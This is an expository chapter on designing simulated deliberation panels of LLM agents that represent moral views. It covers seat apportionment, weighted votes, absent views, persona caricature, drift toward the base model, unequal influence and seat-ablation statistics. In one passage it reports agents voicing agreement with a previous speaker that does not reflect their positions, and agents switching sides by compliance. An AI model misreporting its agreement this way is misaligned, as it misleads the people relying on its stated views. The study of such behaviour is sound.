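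Balinski and Young (1974), in *A New Method for Congressional Apportionment*, proposed a "quota method", which obeys the quota rule and avoids the Alabama paradox but not the population paradox. Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, proved that, under a few basic conditions, the only methods that avoid the population paradox are those that divide each share by a common divisor and round by a fixed rule, except when there are exactly three claimants. These methods sometimes break the quota rule, so with four or more claimants no method can always obey the quota rule and always avoid the population paradox. With three, Webster's method does both.

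The classic proofs assumed that a larger claimant never gets fewer seats than a smaller one. Varshney (2026), in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*, offers a proof for four claimants without that assumption. The proof compares panels of different sizes, so the question remains open for a panel of fixed size. According to the preprint, ChatGPT helped with the proofs.

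These theorems matter little for a panel that meets once, because the designer can look at the seats and see whether they are reasonable. They matter more when she runs the debate at several sizes or tries a range of credences, because a view might then lose all its seats only because of rounding, which would make the results hard to compare. Webster's method is the best default in those cases. Young argues that it is essentially the only method that avoids both paradoxes and favors neither large nor small claimants over time. It occasionally breaks the quota rule, but this seems a minor drawback.

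### How many seats to have

Kira's credences divide ten seats exactly into 4, 3, 1 and 2, but finer shares need more seats. Newberry and Ord note that fractions of a percentage point would require more than their 100 delegates. Their delegates are imaginary, so adding more takes no computation, but each extra seat in a simulated debate means running another agent.

Suppose each agent speaks once in each of three rounds. If every prompt contains all the earlier speeches, the amount the model has to read grows much faster than the panel.

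| Agents | Speeches | Earlier speeches read, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 66 |
| 6 | 18 | 153 |
| 10 | 30 | 435 |
| 100 | 300 | 44,850 |

Going from six agents to ten nearly triples the total amount of text the agents read. The designer can show each agent only the most recent speeches, but with a larger panel those speeches cover fewer rounds. The fifteen-argument limit in Shimao's five-agent committees would cover only a round and a half with ten agents.

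Much of the extra material would also be repetition, since four Human Welfare agents with the same persona and base model will make roughly the same speech four times a round.

A panel can also be too small to seat every view. As a rough guide, Webster's method gives a view its first seat once its exact share reaches about half a seat, so a 10% view needs a panel of five or six and a 5% view needs about ten. Under D'Hondt, a view can need a share of one whole seat. In Kira's case, Animal Welfare gets no seat on the six-seat panel. All four views then tie for the seventh, eighth and ninth seats, so Animal Welfare is certain of a place only when the panel reaches ten.

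### One agent per view, with weighted votes

The designer can avoid rounding by seating one agent for each view and weighting the ballots. Kira's panel would have four agents, with votes worth 40, 30, 10 and 20, and winning would take more than 50. Every view would keep a seat, and the transcript would be short.

| View | Credence | Power with seats 2, 2, 1, 1 | Power with seats 3, 2, 0, 1 | Power with weighted votes |
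|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | 33% | 60% | 42% |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | 33% | 20% | 25% |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | 17% | 0% | 8% |
| No Pork | 20% | 17% | 20% | 25% |

Weighted votes follow the credences more closely here than either six-seat panel does. Ten agents voting in blocks of 4, 3, 1 and 2 would have the same power as the four weighted agents, so adding six agents would change nothing unless agents in the same block argued or voted differently from each other.

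Weighting votes doesn't guarantee that each view's power matches its share, though. With weights of 45, 45 and 10, any two views can outvote the third, so each has a third of the power. With weights of 30, 30, 30 and 10, the smallest view has no power because its votes never change the result. Ties also need a rule. In Kira's case, Human Welfare and Animal Welfare together have exactly as many votes as the other two views.

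A more serious weakness is that a heavy ballot depends on one agent. If the Human Welfare agent misreads the motion, 40 votes go the wrong way, whereas if four agents shared those votes, one mistaken agent would misdirect only 10. Repeating the debate helps, and so does asking each agent for its vote several times and dividing its weight according to the answers. Weighted ballots also leave speaking time equal, which won't suit a designer who thinks a view with four times the credence should get more time to make its case.

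Agents may also defer to a speaker whose vote is worth 40. If they only argue and vote, the designer can keep the weights out of their prompts. Agents who bargain need to know the weights to judge what another delegate's support is worth.

### Choosing between seats and weights

The choice depends mainly on whether a second agent for the same view would add anything. A designer can work through it as follows.

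1. If nobody will count votes, seat one agent for each view and skip the rounding.
2. If votes count, write a second persona for the largest view and run both on a few sample questions. If they give the same arguments and the same votes, use one agent per view with weighted ballots.
3. If they differ in ways that matter, use several seats. Start with the smallest panel on which Webster's method seats every view, and add seats only while the improvement in fit seems worth the longer transcript.
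4. Calculate the Banzhaf index for the chosen seats or weights. If a view has no power, or two views with very different shares have equal power, try another panel size, or report the weighted share of support for each option instead of a single winner.
5. Write down the shares, the rounding method, the panel size and the winning threshold before the first run.

A hospital chair who has one persona for each of four theories would probably stop at the second step and weight the ballots. A health authority is more likely to need several seats for a single outlook, because residents who share an outlook on the triage software may still disagree about when a nurse should overrule it.

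## What happens to views left without a seat

However a designer allocates seats, some views won't get one. She may exclude a view deliberately, or lose it to rounding or a random draw. Some parties can't speak for themselves, and some theories don't exist yet. How much a view's absence matters depends on how its representative would have used the seat.

### What an absent view loses

The most obvious thing a view loses without a seat is its vote. On the six-seat D'Hondt panel, Animal Welfare has no votes, although Kira gives it 10% credence. If no other agent mentions clams, the panel also loses the view's argument, and readers of the transcript may never learn that anyone objects to eating them. The panel also loses the one agent that would have held out against a compromise on linguine.

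Another agent can make up for only some of this. Suppose the Vertebrate Welfare agent mentions that some people think clams can suffer. This brings the argument into the debate, but the agent's persona treats clam welfare as negligible, so it has no reason to reject the linguine. In the parliament that Newberry and Ord propose, even a small minority can bargain with its votes, but without delegates Animal Welfare has no votes to bargain with, even if other agents often mention clams.

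An argument can also change when an agent with a different moral view makes it. A Kantian thinks patients have a right to know that software ranked them. A utilitarian might object to secrecy too, but only because it could damage trust in the hospital. If a survey then finds that secrecy doesn't affect trust, the utilitarian will drop the objection, even though a Kantian would have kept it.

| What the view loses | If another agent raises its argument | If someone notices after the debate |
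|---|---|---|
| Vote | Still lost | A recount can add a vote, but not the effect of the view's speeches on other votes |
| Argument | Mostly recovered, perhaps in a weaker form | Readers can consider it, but the agents never answered it |
| Power to object to a compromise | Recovered only if that agent will hold out for it | Recovered only by reopening the debate |
| Readers' knowledge of the view | Lost if readers credit the argument to the speaker | Recovered with a note |

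Mayoral-Macau and colleagues built KITA AI on the premise that a later stage cannot recover a missing voice. The premise fits their system well, because an unanswered objection counts as conceded in its debates, and the program uses the objections to determine which proposals survive. If a view has no seat, no agent raises its objections to other proposals, and any attack on a proposal that only its agent would have defended succeeds by default. But the premise is too strong, because an argument can still be recovered if someone notices it is missing while the debate is running.

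### The Empty Chair study

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried to supply missing arguments during a live discussion among people. Nineteen undergraduates met for a three-day assembly on campus sustainability. The students had signed up rather than being drawn by lot, and they already cared a good deal about the subject. University staff, faculty and local residents were absent.

In a one-hour session, the students split into four groups to draft questions for a panel of experts. The tool worked as follows.

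1. It transcribed each group's discussion for half an hour.
2. GPT-4o read the transcript and invented three people whom the decision might affect and whose perspectives were missing. Its instructions required at least one of them to have little interest in sustainability.
3. The students read the three biographies and chose one person to explore. The tool then displayed what that person disagreed with and thought the group had overlooked.
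4. The group discussed whether to address those concerns. The facilitator could also generate a question from the invented person's standpoint.

The students rated the tool highest for prompting discussion of missing perspectives. One student remarked of a persona called Tony, a small business owner, that he did care about climate change but couldn't afford to. Two groups' final questions about costs for small businesses closely resembled the tool's suggestions. The students rejected most of its other questions, finding some too general or already on their list. They also got less from personas whose views resembled their own.

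Some doubted whether the tool should present invented people. One student feared that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for inviting them, and suggested that it list the missing points instead. Others liked the biographies because they made a concern feel real. A later version of *The Empty Chair* reports particular skepticism about whether models can portray groups that are already underrepresented.

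The study had no comparison group, so a printed list of objections might have worked just as well. Fulay and Roy also didn't ask any business owners or staff whether the personas resembled them. The personas often included facilities workers, and the organizers could probably have found an actual facilities worker on campus.

Still, the students heard the missing arguments in time to change their questions, and they decided for themselves which arguments to use. A designer can copy this by pausing a simulated debate after the first round and asking someone outside the project which views are missing. Adding an argument at that point takes little work, and every agent can still respond to it.

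### Deliberate exclusions and accidents

A designer who deliberately excludes a view intends it to lose its vote, but she should check that she hasn't also excluded a respectable argument. For example, a rule against views that deny treatment to foreigners might also remove the claim that a hospital has special duties to the district that funds it. Another agent can make that claim without concluding that foreigners should be denied treatment.

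When rounding or a random draw drops a view, nobody has judged it unworthy, so the designer has no reason to leave it out of the discussion. She can switch to weighted votes, enlarge the panel or schedule the view for a later run. If none of these is practical, she can add an agent that speaks and replies for the view but doesn't vote. This adds one agent's speeches and leaves the planned voting weights unchanged.

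### Animals, future people and small children

Some parties, such as animals and future patients, can't brief the author of a persona or complain about the result, so a proxy has to represent their interests. The persona should state which interests it defends and what evidence supports them. For hens, the evidence might come from experiments that let them choose between types of housing. Nobody can know future patients' preferences in detail, but they will almost certainly want accurate medical records.

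Proxies can have interests of their own. A parent in the emergency department wants the best for a sick toddler but may also want to get home to another child. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) note in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma has historically lost out to the medical treatment that caretakers and relatives may favor. Before using a proxy, a designer should check that one is needed, because many autistic people can speak for themselves and a ten-year-old can describe a night in the waiting room.

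When a proxy is unavoidable, using two with different stakes is safer than using one. To represent small children, the designer could write one brief with a parent and another with a pediatric nurse, and record any disagreement between them. She should also limit what the proxy can concede in bargaining, because a toddler can't reject a bad deal later. For example, its persona could set a maximum wait for a feverish infant and refuse any compromise that exceeds it.

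### Theories nobody has formulated

Moral philosophy keeps producing new theories. Care ethics became a distinct theory only in the 1980s, so a panel chosen in 1970 would have had no care ethicist. According to Newberry and Ord, the study of moral uncertainty is itself only a few decades old, apart from some work by Catholic theologians centuries earlier. It is probably sensible for a chair to reserve 10% of her credence for theories that aren't on her list.

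The moral parliament has no obvious place for that 10%. Bostrom starts with a set of mutually exclusive theories, each with a probability. He doesn't say the set must be complete, but an unlisted theory sends no delegates. Newberry and Ord take the credences and options as given. A non-exhaustive search found no established method for representing unformulated theories in a moral parliament.

Philosophers of probability sometimes add a "catch-all", the proposition that none of the listed hypotheses is true. The chair can assign her 10% reserve to it, but it recommends nothing, so its delegates would have no basis for voting. If she divides the 10% among the listed theories in proportion to their credences, their relative weights stay the same and the reserve has no effect. She could instead tell an agent to speak for "none of the above", but the model would probably draw on a theory from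 its training data.

A more useful response is to favor options that the hospital can reverse. Suppose it can either replace its triage nurses with the software permanently or run a one-year trial. The listed theories together score permanent adoption at 10 and the trial at 9. If an overlooked moral objection turns out to be serious, permanent adoption scores −20, while the trial scores −2 because the hospital can stop it. With a 10% chance of such an objection, the expected scores are

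permanent adoption: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.0

trial: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7.9.

The trial has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a serious overlooked objection is above 1 in 19, or about 5%. These scores are invented, and they require the same common scale as expected choice-worthiness. An overlooked consideration could also count in favor of the software, but the hospital can extend a successful trial more easily than it can rehire a department.

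Keeping the present queue isn't necessarily the reversible choice, because if it is killing people, another year of it does harm that nobody can undo. A trial can also become hard to reverse if nurses lose their skills or the software's rankings shape the records that later decisions rely on. The hospital should therefore set a review date and decide in advance how it would return to the old system.

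### Rotating views through several panels

When a designer has more good candidates than seats, she can seat them in turn. For example, she could split twelve views on the triage software into four groups of three and seat one group at a time.

| Group | Views |
|---|---|
| A | Utilitarian, triage nurse, future patients |
| B | Kantian, local religious tradition, patients who cannot follow the intake questions |
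| C | Virtue ethicist, patient from a marginalized group, small children |
| D | Care ethicist, disability-rights advocate, patients who leave before anyone sees them |

The twelve views are split into four groups of three, and each panel seats two groups. This gives six panels: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Every view sits on three panels. Views in the same group meet three times and views in different groups meet once, so all 66 pairs meet. No plan with six-seat panels can do this in fewer debates. Each view has to meet eleven others and can meet only five per panel, so it needs at least three panels. Twelve views with three places each fill 36 seats, or six panels.

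The plan covers larger combinations less well. Three views from three different groups never sit together, which rules out 108 of the 220 possible trios. For example, the nurse, the Kantian and the care ethicist never meet as a trio, though they might have found a compromise that no two of them would think of. If the designer suspects that a particular trio matters, she can put all three in one group or add a seventh panel for them.

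Rotation doesn't save computation either. With three rounds of speeches and the full transcript in every prompt, the six panels read 918 earlier speeches in total, counting repeats, compared with 630 for one panel of twelve. But each transcript is half as long, and the designer can see how each view's representative votes on different panels.

A researcher can pool the arguments from all six debates, noting which panels heard each one. Votes are harder to combine. Suppose a policy wins four panels by 4–2 and loses the other two by 6–0. It has won most panels but lost the combined vote 20–16. Neither result is enough to tell how the twelve views would have voted in a single debate.

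The safest approach is to report each view's three votes separately. If a view's agent supports the same policy every time, its vote probably doesn't depend much on which other views are on the panel. If its vote changes, the designer needs repeat runs to rule out chance. If she needs a single tally, she can give all twelve agents the pooled arguments and let each vote once more. She should also show any compromise to the agents for the six views that weren't on the panel that produced it, so they can object before anyone calls it an agreement.

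### When the agent is a caricature

Giving a view a seat may do little good if the agent misrepresents it. Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined its members would. One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in America. For each identity, the researchers tested four models on six measures, making 24 comparisons. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of those for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

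The models also gave less varied answers than real members of each group. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. Naming a persona "Darnell Pierre" instead of calling him a Black man often made the answers more like those of real Black men, but differences remained.

Wang and colleagues ran these models in 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but the problem persists. *The Chameleon's Limit* found that personas built on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, could differ in several traits and still give the same answer to a sensitive question. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) adds that choosing a better-balanced set of personas corrects neither the outsider's perspective nor the lack of variety within groups.

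A caricature can affect the whole simulation. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) simulated American social media users with personas built from survey answers, including love-or-hate statements such as "You hate Donald Trump". Before the agents had interacted, every Democratic persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican personas described Democrats the same way. Once the simulation began, almost no agents followed members of the other party. Deleting the love-or-hate statements and the party labels from the agents' instructions greatly increased ties between the parties, even though the agents kept their ideologies and political concerns. Deleting them only from the profiles that other agents saw had little effect.

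Reposting messages is very different from debating triage, and no version of the personas matched all the real-world figures. But the result suggests a practical test. A panel designer whose disability-rights persona includes the line "You distrust doctors" can remove it and rerun the debate. If the agent stops rejecting every compromise, the deadlock may have come from that line, which real advocates might not endorse.

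A caricature can be better than an empty seat when a board is looking for objections, since even a crude argument can be useful, as Tony's was to the students. Giving the caricature a vote is riskier, because it may support something the real group would reject, and the group will then be recorded as consenting. Fulay and Roy also warn that weak contributions can make listeners think less of the people a persona is meant to represent.

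*Justice After Identity* calls synthetic representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". It distinguishes personas that copy a group's vocabulary from those that match its average opinions and those that reproduce its members' trade-offs and disagreements with one another. Only the last kind would qualify as a serious simulation of how the group reasons.

The student who wanted the tool to list missing points had a good solution for the other cases. The designer can put an objection to the panel without attributing it to a group. The agents still have to answer it, and nobody can mistake it for the group's testimony. The designer should give a named seat, and certainly a vote, only to a persona that some of the people it represents have read and corrected. If they disagree about the corrections, she may need two personas.

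### What the published roster should say

Michailidis and colleagues recommend publishing both the full text of every persona and the rules used to turn source data into instructions. Readers can then spot a caricature, but they can't see which views are missing, so the roster needs a separate list of omissions. The list below is an invented example for the seven-seat triage panel.

| View without a seat | Reason | What the panel heard |
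|---|---|---|
| "Disabled patients should wait longest" | Excluded under a rule written before the list | The utilitarian had to say whether the score would have this effect |
| Local religious tradition | The chaplains expected it to add no separate argument | Nothing |
| Patients who leave before anyone sees them | The hospital found none who could check a persona | An unattributed objection in the second round |
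| Small children | No seat available | Written statements from a parent and a pediatric nurse |
| Theories nobody has formulated | Unknown | Nothing; the board will review its decision after a year |

If the panel votes, the list should also show each omitted view's share and whether its votes could have changed the result. The designer can calculate this in a few minutes for a view lost to rounding, but if a view might have persuaded other agents, she can only say she doesn't know, unless she reruns the debate with that view included.

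The list of excluded views should appear next to the verdict, because few readers will look for it in an appendix. It should name whoever excluded the views and explain how to challenge those decisions. If a patient writes in to say that the panel missed something, the hospital should add the objection to the record and say whether it will reopen the debate.

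## Testing whether the choice of seats changed the result

Choosing the seats carefully achieves little if the agents reach the same result whoever sits on the panel. To rule this out, the designer has to run the debate many times, with and without particular seats. Reading a transcript isn't enough, and neither is comparing ADEPT's two panels, because Zohny ran each only once. Several experiments on simulated discussion suggest what the designer might find.

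### Groups that end in the same place

Chaemin Jang and colleagues also had their Korean personas, which reflected public opinion poorly, discuss the policy questions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, six agents talked for three rounds, each speaking once a round after reading the whole transcript. Three agents started on each side, based on their own survey answers. The researchers asked every agent for its position before the discussion and after each round, and kept those answers out of the transcript.

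Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. On six of the seven questions with balanced groups, the even split became a clear majority. Two further tests suggest that little of this change came from persuasion.

In one test, the researchers started some groups entirely in favor of a policy and others entirely against it. On six of seven questions, these groups and the balanced ones ended close together. Some groups ended with a majority for a position that none of their members had held at first. For example, groups of six agents running on GPT-6-luna that all began by preferring a better school curriculum to more childcare ended with all six in favor of childcare.

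The other test was a no-contact control, which the researchers call a sealed monologue. The same agents spoke three times, but each saw only its own earlier speeches. The table shows the average number of the six agents that favored the first policy at the end, when the main model, GPT-6-sol, played all of them. Every group started with three agents in favor of that policy.

| Policy, and the alternative | After discussion | After monologues |
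|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection first, over growth first | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger environmental penalties, over voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapting to climate change, over switching to clean energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy technology, over recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare, over a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits for families, over cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
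| Looser income limits on home loans, over special housing provisions | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, agents moved about as far in monologue, where they heard nobody, as in discussion, where they heard five others. The average difference was close to zero, with a 90% interval within half an agent either way.

Hearing others had a small effect that the averages don't show. With GPT-6-sol, the difference between a group's discussion and its monologue was about a third of an agent larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this extra difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas were fairly evenly split in the survey. A panel of rival moral theories may be divided more as the personas were on that question than as they were on the others.

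Jang and colleagues also held debates among the agents they had built from participants in the nuclear reactor poll. Among the real participants, support for resuming construction went from 59.3% to 59.2% during the deliberation. But in all six models, the simulated debates ended with a majority for halting construction.

The agents in the policy discussions had life stories, while those in the poll debates had only a few facts such as age, occupation and party. Neither group had written moral commitments or instructions restating which side they had started on. A Kantian persona might keep its starting position longer, because its instructions precede every speech it makes.

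### What the agents drift toward

A common explanation is that agents drift back toward the base model's own position regardless of their personas. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, report that agents' final stances remained anchored in the base model's prior leanings. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that in debates among Republican, Democratic and neutral agents, the Republicans shifted more than the Democrats, which the researchers took as a sign that the models lean Democratic. The neutral agents did not side with whichever partisan agent shared their base model.

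A model's leaning can also affect every persona before the debate begins. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* used everyday disputes in which human judges, on average, blamed the two sides equally. On three of the four models, every persona group blamed the person telling the story more than the other side, and the groups differed only in how much more. Seating a libertarian beside an authoritarian would therefore have added less disagreement than one would expect from their labels.

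However, "the model's own position" can depend on how someone asks for it. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol, with no persona, whether climate policy should put adaptation or clean energy first, and it chose adaptation 1% of the time. When it answered as Korean citizens, 97% chose adaptation, and the balanced discussions ended with nearly all six agents on that side. A designer who had questioned only the model without a persona would have predicted drift in the wrong direction. Designers should also question the personas separately before the discussion and treat the majority view among them as the likely outcome.

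### Holding agents to their views

Jang and colleagues reduced the drift by giving each agent one extra line before its first speech, stating which side it supported. The share of agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero with GPT-6-sol and from 46% to 11% with Claude-Haiku-5.5. Having agents argue for their side in an opening speech worked about as well.

Agents seem to have kept their positions largely because they could see their own earlier speeches. When the researchers removed those speeches from the prompt for the final survey, between 14% and 65% of the agents chose the other side, depending on the model.

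Restating the agents' positions keeps each view represented, but hardly any agents change sides, and the final vote mostly repeats the designer's instructions. If she doesn't restate them, a view may vanish from the debate by the third round even though its seat is still occupied. Neither setting reliably produces what a board would prefer, which is agents that give up a position when, and only when, they have a good reason.

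In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions, and a model's last answer was the same as its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. However, models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. An agent's stated agreement is therefore weak evidence that its position has changed.

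The contrast with the Korean discussions has at least two possible explanations. Qian's models received all the initial answers at every turn, which may have had the same effect as restating a position. They also had no personas, so they started from the model's usual answer and could not drift toward it.

The designer can ease the dilemma by restating an agent's moral commitments and leaving its verdict open. For instance, the designer can keep reminding the Kantian that patients are owed reasons, without telling it to oppose the triage software. The designer can also separate advocates from deciders and restate positions only to the advocates. The deciders are then the most likely to drift, so the no-contact control matters most for them.

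Presenting some arguments without names may also help. Jang and colleagues gave the agents from the nuclear poll an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. With GPT-6-sol, 75% switched sides when the argument had no source, but only 18% did when it was attributed to another participant. When the researchers presented it as the agent's own last speech, 93% switched. Unattributed arguments would probably lead more agents on a panel to change their positions, although agents that switch this often may be complying rather than thinking the argument through.

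### Starting with more varied agents

Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* includes a small test of personas that specify commitments but leave the policy choice open. It builds on a larger benchmark, *Can LLMs deliberate?*, with 1,980 runs of five agents each, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 combinations of models and settings. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between, to measure how much answers change without it.

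Each agent rated a list of considerations and ranked several policies, as the human members had done. Flechtner measured a group's diversity as the average distance between its members' answers.

| Group | Diversity before | Diversity after |
|---|---|---|
| Human assemblies | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| Agents told simply to deliberate | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Agents given detailed norms for deliberation | 6.5 | 6.8 |

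The agents started with about a third as much diversity as the people. People moved closer together as they talked, while the agents moved slightly apart. Groups that mixed base models started at about 9.5, so mixing models helps only a little. These differences did not show in the quality of the talk. On a scale from 0 to 4 for features such as respect and justification, the agents averaged 2.94 and a human comparison group averaged 2.98.

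The agents in these runs had no personas. In a pilot of 60 further discussions, Flechtner gave them personas built from clusters of human opinion. Each cluster got one seat regardless of its size, even though the clusters on one topic contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 people. The personas described which considerations mattered to each cluster, and the agents had to work out which policies followed.

Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level. This is partly expected, because the method gives tiny clusters full seats and builds each persona from its cluster's most distinctive opinions. During the discussions, the agents' agreement about considerations rose by 0.066, close to the 0.077 rise in the human assemblies on those topics. Agreement about policies rose by 0.104 among the people but did not change significantly among the agents.

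Flechtner concludes that the agents tend to adjust their reasons to fit the policies they already prefer. The design may have contributed to this. The second survey showed each agent its previous answers, and the persona instructions told it to keep its viewpoint throughout. Both resemble the restated positions in the Korean study. But the agents also saw their earlier ratings of considerations, so this can't fully explain why only the policy rankings stayed the same.

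The pilot covered only three topics and two models. If the pattern holds more widely, the roster would strongly affect the vote in debates with personas like these, because agents would end with roughly the policy preferences they started with. The debate would change little except the reasons they gave.

### Equal seats and unequal influence

Even when every view has one seat, some agents affect the result more than others. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,947 simulated deliberations. In each, five agents represented five simulated Americans and discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities, such as different ways to protect privacy from AI systems. A separate model then wrote the group's budget.

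The researchers measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched what a persona had wanted beforehand. They added up the differences across the four priorities, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If a persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gave 25 to each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their total is 20, so the match is 80 points.

They also randomly assigned each agent's instructions and place in the speaking order. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their preferred numbers or spoke later. Of the five base models, Claude-Opus-5 had the most influence and Mistral-Large the least. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

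A second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations that all used Gemini models, gives a sense of scale. Each figure for length and cooperativeness is the measured slope multiplied by the full range of the instruction.

| Comparison | Gain in match with the persona's budget |
|---|---|
| Own group's budget, compared with budgets from groups the persona wasn't in | 6.2 points |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 points |
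| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | about 3.1 points |
| Stating preferred numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

The gap between a very brief agent and a wordy one was more than half the benefit of being in the group. A designer who wants each seat to have roughly equal influence should therefore set the same word limit for everyone, shuffle the speaking order, and either use one base model or rotate the models among the seats.

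Cooperativeness is harder to equalize, because stubbornness can be part of a view. A persona that holds some acts to be forbidden shouldn't bargain as freely as one that weighs harms and benefits. These figures also come from debates in which a model wrote the final budget and may have given extra weight to the latest messages, so late speakers might gain less in a secret ballot.

### Comparing arguments as well as votes

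The choice of seats can change what the panel considers without changing the verdict. Wan and colleagues tested how well discussions preserve information. They broke 710 moral disputes and 1,044 news issues into short facts and marked those that could change someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position. The researchers then tracked which facts still appeared in the agents' contributions after each of three rounds.

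In the moral disputes, when all agents could read one another, GPT-4.1's groups still mentioned about 47% of the important facts in the third round, compared with 77% for Gemini 3 and 78% for Qwen 3.5. The largest loss in any of the tests was 72%. Agents needn't repeat themselves, so a fact they don't mention in round three isn't necessarily forgotten. But if each prompt includes only recent speeches, or the board reads only the closing statements, that fact is effectively lost.

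The designer should list the arguments and facts in each run, note who introduced them, and check which ones the agents were still considering when they voted. Whoever compiles the list shouldn't know which panel produced the transcript. Suppose the worry about biased records comes up in 18 of 20 runs with the marginalized patient's agent and in 17 of 20 without it. Other agents evidently raise that point too, so the seat adds little to the range of arguments, though its agent may make the point better.

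It also helps to look at panels where the view had no seat. In another experiment by Anthis and colleagues, simulated personas named the rule they most wanted in a policy on groups of AI agents. They found it in their own group's policy 90% of the time and in the policy of a group they hadn't been in 69% of the time, so the 90% figure alone would overstate their influence.

Scores for discussion quality are a poor substitute for these comparisons. On almost every measure in the Korean study, groups in which nobody changed sides scored about as well as groups in which 47% did, or better.

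### Changing one seat at a time

A designer can test her own panel as follows.

1. Write down the outcome to compare, the number of runs and a few equivalent wordings of the case.
2. Run the full panel repeatedly, varying the wording and the speaking order. This shows how much the result varies when the seats stay the same.
3. Run the same agents without contact, so that each sees only its own speeches before voting.
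4. Remove one seat and run the debate the same number of times. Put it back and remove the next.
5. Compare the winning options, the remaining agents' votes and the arguments.

Suppose the hospital's seven-seat panel now votes. With the triage nurse, a one-year trial of the software wins 16 of 20 runs, or 80%. Without the nurse, it wins 8 of 20, or 40%. The difference is 40 percentage points, but another 40 runs would probably give a somewhat different figure. A rough standard error for the difference is

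√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 28 points, either side of the estimate, so it runs from 12 to 68 points. The nurse's seat very likely raised the trial's chance of winning, but the effect could be modest or very large. More runs narrow the range. The table assumes the rates stay at 80% and 40%.

| Runs of each panel | Rough 95% interval for the difference |
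|---|---|
| 5 | −15 to 95 points |
| 10 | 1 to 79 points |
| 20 | 12 to 68 points |
| 80 | 26 to 54 points |

This formula is unreliable with only a few runs, and it gives no useful interval with one run of each panel. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs.

The designer can then separate the effect of the nurse's vote from the nurse's influence on the other agents. She recounts the 20 full-panel ballots without the nurse's vote, treating a tie as a loss. Suppose the trial still wins 13 of them, so its win rate drops from 80% to 65%. The nurse's own vote then accounts for 15 of the 40 points. The other 25 points reflect how the nurse's presence affected the other agents. They are the gap between 65% and the 40% win rate on panels where the nurse never spoke. The rough interval for those 25 points runs from −5 to 55, so 20 runs are too few to be confident that the nurse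 influenced anyone.

Removing an agent also shortens the transcript, which could affect the votes by itself. Qian addressed a similar problem by comparing a real argument with neutral filler of the same length. A designer can likewise keep the nurse's turns but replace their content with a plain restatement of the case.

Testing all seven seats takes 160 runs, 20 for the full panel and 20 for each reduced one. It also makes a false alarm more likely. If no seat mattered and the seven tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero. She should treat the first round as a search for seats that might matter, then check those with new runs.

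The no-contact runs help explain why a seat matters. If the tallies are about the same with and without contact, the seats affect the result mainly through the votes they bring, and polling the personas separately would take less computation. If the verdict stays the same whichever seat she removes, she should compare it with the answer the personas give when questioned alone. A match suggests drift, but different moral views can also agree for good reasons, and she may be able to tell from the arguments which explanation is more likely.

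### Whether a second agent adds more than a vote

The same approach can show whether a second agent adds anything for a view besides an extra vote. The designer should compare how the agents for other views vote with and without the second agent. If their votes don't change, she can give the first agent a double vote instead and save the computation.

Suppose five other agents sit with the utilitarian, and the designer runs each version of the panel 20 times.

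| Version of the panel | Average votes from the five others for the utilitarian's option |
|---|---|
| One utilitarian | 2.1 |
| One utilitarian with twice the word limit | 2.8 |
| Two utilitarians | 2.9 |

The second utilitarian gains 0.8 of a vote from the other agents. If the number of votes has a standard deviation of 1.2 from run to run, the rough 95% interval is 0.1 to 1.5, which is evidence that the second utilitarian has influence beyond its own vote. But doubling the first utilitarian's word limit has nearly the same effect, so the gain may come from extra speaking time, as the results on message length would suggest.

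To show that the second agent's own arguments matter, the designer needs to find an argument that only this agent makes and that other agents adopt before voting for the utilitarian's option. She can then rerun the debate with that argument replaced in the speeches by neutral text of the same length. If the others' votes fall back toward 2.1, the second agent contributed something that a double vote or a longer speech would not have.
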